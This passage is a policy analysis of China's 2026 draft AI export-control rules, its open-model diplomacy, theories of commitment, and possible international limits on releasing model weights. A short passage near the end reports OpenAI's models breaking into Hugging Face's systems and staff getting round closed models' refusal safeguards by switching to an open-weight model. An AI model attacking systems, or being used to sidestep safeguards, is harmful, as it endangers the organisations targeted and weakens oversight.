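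For now the provision has few possible beneficiaries, because only China and Russia are known to have completed their domestic procedures for joining. MOFCOM could treat all signatories as members, but it has not said it will.

### The first registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese developer, had registered without difficulty and "completed open-sourcing and licensing for overseas use" (完成开源和海外授权使用). It did not name the models or say what each company had done.

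English-language reports made this sound more like a permit. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, quoted a translation saying the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) used the word "approval". The Chinese sentence mentions neither rights nor approval, and the announcement gives MOFCOM no power to approve a registration. The companies had notified the ministry under the interim rule and then proceeded.

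The two cases show that registration took less than a week and that at least one company registered an open release. They don't show that the licensing system works smoothly, because no licensing system for these technologies exists yet. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one state-run account whose aim was to calm the market, and neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters, according to Stan. Officials would also have had good reason to let the first two well-known applicants through quickly. A harder test would be a model that is very good at finding ways to break into computers.

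### GLM-5.3, a hard case that came too early

One such model, GLM-5.3, was already in circulation. Z.ai released it on 14 August 2026 and published its weights two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.3 was the best at cyber tasks of the open-weight models it had evaluated, about four months behind the leading American models.

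Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusually strong cyber skills. On a test called ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 carried out a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's behaviour in 4% of trials, against 6% for Mythos Preview. Both models worked in sealed test environments, so the results measure capability and are not evidence of criminal use.

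By the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model that came close to Mythos Preview on these tests. The draft rules do not cover its weights because they were public before 16 October.

Z.ai would have to judge for itself whether GLM-5.3's successor was on the list, and its record suggests that this is difficult. The company said that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities had advanced faster than it expected during post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's skills and behaviour. If Z.ai decided that the successor contained restricted technology for finding vulnerabilities, it could apparently still publish the weights under an automatic licence. To prevent this, officials would have to classify the model as prohibited malicious-code technology or make an exception to the automatic licence.

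Yuyuan Tantian argues for releasing such models on safety grounds. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer. When weights are public, research institutes and governments with modest budgets can look for dangers and reproduce one another's findings, so safety no longer depends on the judgement of a few leading companies. The tests of GLM-5.3 partly support this, since two American organizations examined a Chinese model closely and reported its capabilities. But by the time such results appear, the developer can no longer withdraw the weights, so the argument supports giving outside testers access before release at least as well as it supports release itself.

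### Competing readings

Early headlines disagreed on whether China was closing its models or keeping them open. Stan's first report said that open-source technology was exempt, which is true of models already published but not of future ones. A more exact report from the Chinese business news service Caixin (财新网), *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), said that exports of models above 2 trillion parameters would be restricted, that past open releases were excluded and that future ones could get automatic licences.

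Reuters, in the report carried by AsiaOne, described the draft as the latest move in China's rivalry with the United States to limit transfers of technology that Beijing considers vital. It added that the distinction between services and technology could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. Rong saw the draft as the start of a new stage in which "technological sovereignty" comes first and the catalogue defines which technologies are core national assets.

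Xinhua reported that MOFCOM called the revision routine, one of several since 2001, and said it was not aimed at any particular country. That somewhat understates the change, since the list covers the country's best-known AI models for the first time. Yuyuan Tantian defends the draft but is more open about its uses. It describes "targeted interception" of transfers that could endanger national security, including sensitive technology exported under the guise of commercial cooperation. It also hopes that other countries will adopt China's technical standards, which would give China more influence over international rules.

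ChinaTechNews concluded that Beijing wants to control how its AI models spread, not necessarily to stop them from spreading. This reading fits the text best because it accounts for both the generous treatment of APIs and open releases and the closer control of private transfers. The other readings tend to play down one or the other. ChinaTechNews's reading leaves open how officials will use that control.

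Companies had some influence on the draft. Yuyuan Tantian reports that the ministries began preparing it in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading developers. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part, said some technical limits had changed since the first version to keep up with the industry, and the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. The exemptions may therefore result as much from lobbying by developers as from diplomacy.

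The two lawyers said companies now mainly wanted clearer instructions. A developer would need to know which rankings decide the top ten and as of what date, whether a retrained version of a public model counts as new technology, and how long an automatic licence takes to be issued.

The ministries had not issued the final catalogue by 22 October, according to EconoTimes, and there is no sign that they have done so since the consultation closed on 15 November. As of early December 2026, registration therefore appears to be the only part of the announcement that companies have to obey. Two earlier revisions of the catalogue, which began consultation in December 2022 and January 2025, took about twelve and six months respectively. At that pace, the final rules would arrive between April and October 2027, and Chinese developers would publish several more generations of models under the interim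 rule.

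## Whether China's promises limit what it can agree to abroad

MOFCOM's draft rules would let China decide on each new model as it appears. An international agreement to withhold some weights would commit China for longer, and the commitment would be visible to the governments to which it has recommended open models. As of early December 2026, China had neither endorsed nor rejected such an agreement in public. Its representatives have praised open models and called for safer AI, but have avoided saying what should happen when the two conflict.

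### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

In February 2025, Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio argued about open models on a panel held alongside the Paris AI summit. Fu is a former Chinese vice foreign minister who now works at Tsinghua University. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had just led 96 experts in writing a report on AI safety.

According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu argued that open source was the most effective way to stop AI from causing harm, because more people could find and fix problems. Bengio objected that it also let criminals misuse the technology, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT.

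Fu's institute, Tsinghua CISS, published a more careful version of her argument in *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). In it, she says that open source helps people find weaknesses "despite its risks", and that she worries more about the complete opacity of some large companies' models. She attributes this view to China's academics and companies, not to its government.

Fu argues for openness on safety grounds, so her argument would favour withholding a model that helped attackers much more than it helped the people looking for flaws. Safety concerns would not as easily justify setting aside a promise to share technology with poorer countries, and she does not mention such a promise in either account.

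### Statements that China signed or issued

China signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and Britain did not. The signatories supported practical solutions "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". The reference to countries' frameworks leaves each government free to apply its own laws, so a Chinese export licence would be compatible with the statement. Nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and India but not China, also founded a platform to support digital public goods in AI.

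The signatories also took note of voluntary commitments that AI companies had made in Seoul in May 2024. One of those companies, China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised not to deploy a model if it could not keep severe risks below thresholds it would set itself. The company's promise is close to a limit on release, but it does not commit the Chinese government.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke there about the gap between rich and poor countries and said countries have the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the foreign ministry's summary, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). The summary does not mention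 open models. A right to choose among products is also weaker than a right to obtain the weights, because a customer who chooses a closed service does not get them.

Chinese officials made the case for open models at another UN event in Geneva that week. "Open source is good for all countries and all groups and all people," said Yu Xiaohui, quoted in Semafor's *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026). Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the institute that warned at home about cyberattacks using open coding models. Officials from Russia, Pakistan, Zambia and the Maldives spoke at the same session.

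Ten days later, the Chinese chair of WAIC issued a statement that supported open-source development and asked countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, the most capable models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). These safeguards could range from training a model to refuse dangerous requests to keeping its weights private.

### The talks with the United States

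At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to hold AI talks, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first round in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not on the agenda.

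MOFCOM said the AI talks with the US were part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). The officials discussing AI safety therefore also negotiate tariffs, which would make it easier to trade a limit on models for something else.

That week, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the rules on AI exactly as they were, and that this was "China's position also". Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that this let China look like the responsible party while Trump claimed it shared his hands-off approach. Neither man mentioned released weights in the remarks she quotes.

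At the end of Xi's visit, China and the United States agreed to continue their AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Bessent said in November that he also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two governments had heard each other's views but had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

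Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This military commitment is the most specific restraint on AI to come out of the talks.

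There is no public sign that either government has asked the other to limit the release of weights. The United States had its own reasons not to ask. In September, Bessent told Congress that the country needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). China has therefore not had to refuse such a request, so its silence is weak evidence that its promises limit what it can agree to.

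It is also unclear from the published accounts how the incident channel would handle open-weight models. If a gang in a third country ran a Chinese model on its own machines to attack an American hospital, China might not know about the attack, and so could not report it, until the Americans told it.

### How a public promise can bind a government

Political scientists have two well-known explanations of how a government's words can restrict what it does later. James Fearon set out the first in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). He asked why one government should believe another's threat when any government can bluff. He argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down looks weak or incompetent at home. Fearon called the resulting loss an audience cost and assumed that it grows as a crisis goes on.

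Suppose a war would cost a government 10 units, net of anything it might win, and each week of public threats adds 2 units to the cost of backing down. For the first five weeks, the government would rather back down than fight. After that, backing down costs more than the war, so the government is committed, and an opponent who understands this has reason to give way.

The same comparison applies to China's promise, which binds officials only while China would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. If China would lose 10 units of security or profit by publishing a powerful model, and 4 units of goodwill by withholding it, officials will withhold it. Each time Xi repeats the promise, China may stand to lose more by breaking it. But the losses from keeping it may also grow, because each generation of models is more capable and more valuable.

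Fearon had mainly voters in mind, so he thought democracies could commit themselves more firmly. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that powerful insiders can also punish leaders in many authoritarian states. But few people in China, inside or outside the leadership, seem likely to punish an official for withholding a model from Kenya or Brazil, and some would applaud. Chinese developers have the most reason to object, and they would be doing so to protect their business.

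Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found in 2011 that leaders usually keep their threats ambiguous so that they can back down. China's texts use similarly cautious phrases, such as "non-sensitive technology resources" and "in a responsible manner", which let officials withhold a model and deny that they have broken a promise. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that Americans judged a president less harshly for backing down if he cited new information. Foreign governments might also judge China less harshly for withholding a model if its officials cited worrying test results.

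Frank Schimmelfennig's explanation suits China better, because the pressure comes from other governments. In *The Community Trap* (2001), he asked why the European Union agreed to admit countries from central and eastern Europe, although several members expected to lose money or influence. For decades, western European governments had said their community was open to all European democracies. After 1989, the applicants and their supporters inside the Union quoted those words back to them. Opponents could not openly reject enlargement without seeming to betray the community's values, so they gave way without changing their minds. Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment.

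### Could other governments trap China?

For China's promises to limit what it can agree to abroad, a partner would first have to quote them back to China, and they are easy to find. In June 2026, a Chinese official said the country "firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models", according to China Daily. At WAIC a month later, Guterres (2026) called the 2023 Initiative "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership".

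A government would also have to value open models enough to risk annoying China. One that hopes for Chinese loans, training places or a weather system would probably complain in private, if at all. Pakistan has come closest to making the argument publicly. Its foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that measures taken for safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open source. The same objection would apply equally to a Chinese decision to withhold weights, but Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO and is unlikely to be the first to raise it against China.

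The next condition is a coalition, and China has helped to organize possible members through WAICO and the Group of Friends it leads with Zambia. But most of these governments have asked for training, computing power and access to models, and they could get all three without model weights. A coalition would be more likely to form if many countries had built public services on Chinese weights and needed the next version.

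The eastern Europeans also had allies inside the Union, such as Germany and Britain, that wanted enlargement for their own reasons. Developing countries' most useful allies may be inside China. When MOFCOM consulted developers about its export rules, companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek could have argued that limits would contradict what Xi had said, and the foreign ministry could have argued the same. The promise would then have strengthened people who already wanted open release. Minutes or interviews showing that officials gave way to this argument would be good evidence of entrapment, but none have appeared.

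Breaking the promise would also have to damage China's credibility. That would happen only if other governments noticed that releases had stopped and blamed the state. Both are uncertain, because a company that held back a model at an official's request could call it a business decision. An announced ban would be much easier to blame on the government.

The damage would be greater if countries could switch to good American or European open-weight models. Without that choice, a ministry might resent China's decision but keep paying for a Chinese service.

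Schimmelfennig's case also differs from China's because the European Union's members belonged to a community with courts, treaties and a shared idea of what a European democracy was. China describes itself as part of the Global South, but that group has not agreed on what a loyal member owes the others. Shame therefore puts less pressure on China than it did on reluctant European governments.

### The vaccine pledge of 2020

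China has made a similar promise before. On 18 May 2020, before China had an approved COVID-19 vaccine, Xi told the World Health Assembly that any such vaccine developed in China would become "a global public good". He said this would help make vaccines accessible and affordable in developing countries.

Chinese companies later supplied many doses of Covid-19 vaccine. In August 2021, Xi set a target of providing two billion doses to the world by the end of the year, and the government said it had met it. The target included sales as well as donations, and Bridge Consulting, a Beijing company that tracked the shipments, counted roughly five doses sold for every one donated. Some of the sales were expensive. Hungary's published contract with Sinopharm, a state-owned manufacturer, set a price of €31.50 a dose, many times what the EU was paying for AstraZeneca's vaccine.

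China also joined COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, in October 2020. Chinese companies arranged for partners in countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Egypt to finish and bottle vaccines from Chinese ingredients. This created some local industry, but the partners still depended on their Chinese suppliers.

The patent talks were a more direct test of the pledge. In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed that World Trade Organization members suspend intellectual property rights on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. China did not co-sponsor the proposal. It gave clear public support to negotiations in May 2021, after the United States announced that it would back a waiver for vaccines.

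In June 2022, the members settled on a narrower decision that made it easier for developing countries to produce and export patented vaccines without the patent owner's consent. The United States did not want China to benefit. China objected to wording that would exclude it by name or by its share of exports, but voluntarily promised not to use the new freedoms. China gave up very little because it already made its own vaccines.

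This record suggests that the Chinese government can call something a public good while selling it and keeping control of the technology. The same approach to AI would mean cheap API access, some donated services and a few jointly run data centres, while the weights of the best models stayed in China. Officials could describe that as keeping their promise, much as they did with vaccine sales.

The comparison with vaccines has limits. China never gave away the means of making its vaccines, so nobody could accuse it of taking them back. But developers abroad already have the weights of leading Chinese models and expect more, so ending the releases would be more conspicuous than never having offered any. Vaccines were also scarce, which gave China a reason to charge for each dose and vaccinate its own people first. Officials could not cite scarcity as a reason to withhold a model's weights.

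The vaccine case also offers little evidence that developing countries punish China for falling short of its pledges. Demand for Chinese vaccines fell from late 2021, mainly because Western ones had become available and many governments thought they worked better.

### Reasons for openness that need no promise

Chinese companies and officials have had at least four other reasons to favour open models. Each would stop applying under different conditions, so they can be tested.

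| Reason | How it favours open weights | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of chips | Foreign companies run the models on their own machines | Chinese companies get enough chips to serve the world themselves |
| Winning foreign users | Developers try a free model, and some later pay for services | Users become dependent enough to accept a closed successor |
| Competition among Chinese companies | A company that closes its model loses users to one that does not | All the leading companies close their models together |
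| Resistance to US-led rules | Free models weaken American control over who gets AI | China gains a large say in writing the rules |

Chinese AI companies are short of chips. People in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that companies still trained their leading models mostly on American hardware, rented through partners abroad. A company with too few chips cannot easily serve customers on every continent, but if it publishes its model's weights, hosts elsewhere can run the model on their own chips. If this explains China's openness, China would become less open as its chips improved, whatever it had promised.

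Winning foreign users has become more important to Chinese AI companies because few people in China pay for text-based AI services. But this gives them a reason to stay open only while openness brings in customers. A company with millions of loyal users might earn more by publishing an older model and charging for its best one.

A single company hesitates to close its models because it could lose users to a Chinese rival that stays open. The government could remove that risk by ordering every leading developer to withhold its weights, and so end open release without much resistance from industry. Managers who wanted more income from their APIs might even welcome the order.

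DeepSeek fits the commercial explanations less well. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, and says its valuation rests partly on expected state support. DeepSeek intends to keep releasing its model weights. If the state is paying for those releases, they could be as much a diplomatic choice as a commercial one, though national prestige would also explain them.

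China's resistance to American rules predates its promises. In the same collection, the researcher Kristy Loke traces China's strategy of openness to 2018, when American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE convinced Chinese leaders that they could not rely on foreign technology. They tried to produce more at home while keeping links with innovators abroad. Loke thinks China's commitment to openness is long-term, and that whether it takes the form of open weights is "almost beside the point". If she is right, China could publish fewer weights and share more know-how and infrastructure without seeing this as a change of course.

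Together, these reasons explain most of what Chinese companies have done so far, and the diplomatic promise explains little more. The promise may still influence officials when their other reasons weaken. The best test would be a model that is safe to publish and popular in developing countries, but more profitable to keep closed. If the government pressed or paid its developer to release the weights, the promise would be the most natural explanation. Kimi K3 was not such a test, because Moonshot wanted to publish it.

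The promise might also have mattered in the disagreement over export controls in the summer of 2026. Graylin offers three explanations for why laboratory leaders reported no pressure to close their models while Reuters reported talks about restrictions. The companies may not have known about the talks, the ministries may have disagreed, or the planned restrictions may have been narrow. The promise would have been useful as an argument only if the ministries disagreed. The draft rules that followed were lenient toward open release, which fits the second and third explanations equally well.

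### Limits that China could accept

China's wording lets it accept several kinds of limits without openly abandoning its promise. These limits differ mainly in who would write the rules and how many models the rules would cover.

| Limit | How China could defend it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A rule agreed at the UN | Developing countries helped to write it | The United States rejects global rules |
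| No release of tools for cyberattacks | Poorer countries are victims too | Defenders need the same abilities |
| No release of models that help make biological or chemical weapons | Almost every government already bans these weapons | Testers have to agree on how much help is too much |
| Tests before release, with no common ban | Each country still decides for itself | Companies may refuse access or hide results |
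| A pact between China and the United States | The two have the most powerful models | It looks like the exclusive club that China condemns |

A UN rule would be the easiest to reconcile with China's diplomacy, since Chinese officials call the UN the main channel for governing AI, but it would be very hard to obtain. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Without American participation, Chinese companies would have to withhold models that their American competitors could publish. China can therefore support a UN rule in principle with little risk of having to obey one, so other governments could learn little about its intentions from that support.

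A limit on cyberattack tools has more practical support. Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw cybersecurity as a weakness the US and China share and a possible subject for cooperation. MOFCOM's draft would prohibit exports of some AI technology for producing malicious code.

But an attack in the summer of 2026 gave Chinese diplomats a good argument against a broad limit on open-weight models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to defend them with closed American models, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council about this. A hospital or bank in a developing country might need such a model for the same reason. A limit would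 be easier to justify if it covered only models much more capable than those defenders already had, or if trusted defenders could still get access.

Governments could start more narrowly, with biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council that they first ban using AI to make such weapons, and later build ways to check one another's compliance. A ban on *use* would not restrict the release of weights. Governments would also have to withhold models that gave substantial help, which would probably affect only a small number of models. Few leaders in the Global South would demand the right to download such a model.

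Testing before release would demand the least of China. Participants at the summer's AI meetings generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government safety institutes, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

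China has some of the skills needed to test AI models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models and runs a widely used set of tests. But Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin, found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally require companies to let it examine their models before release. China would need to give some institution that power before it could promise other governments that its companies' models had passed a test.

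The two countries could also cooperate without a common rule. Graylin heard participants in Shanghai cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and safe distances while remaining rivals. An AI equivalent would be a shared list of incident types, a reporting form and tests that both sides recognize. None of this would take a model away from anyone, so it would not conflict with China's promise.

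A delay before publishing weights might be the easiest real limit for China to accept. Some developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai, have already waited a week or two after launching a model before publishing its weights. If governments agreed on a three-month delay for the most capable models, testers would have time to look for serious dangers, and software companies could fix weaknesses the models had found in their software. Users in Kampala or Jakarta would still get the weights, but later than they do now. A delay would fail if testers found a danger that nobody could fix in time, because governments would then have to decide whether to extend the delay indefinitely.
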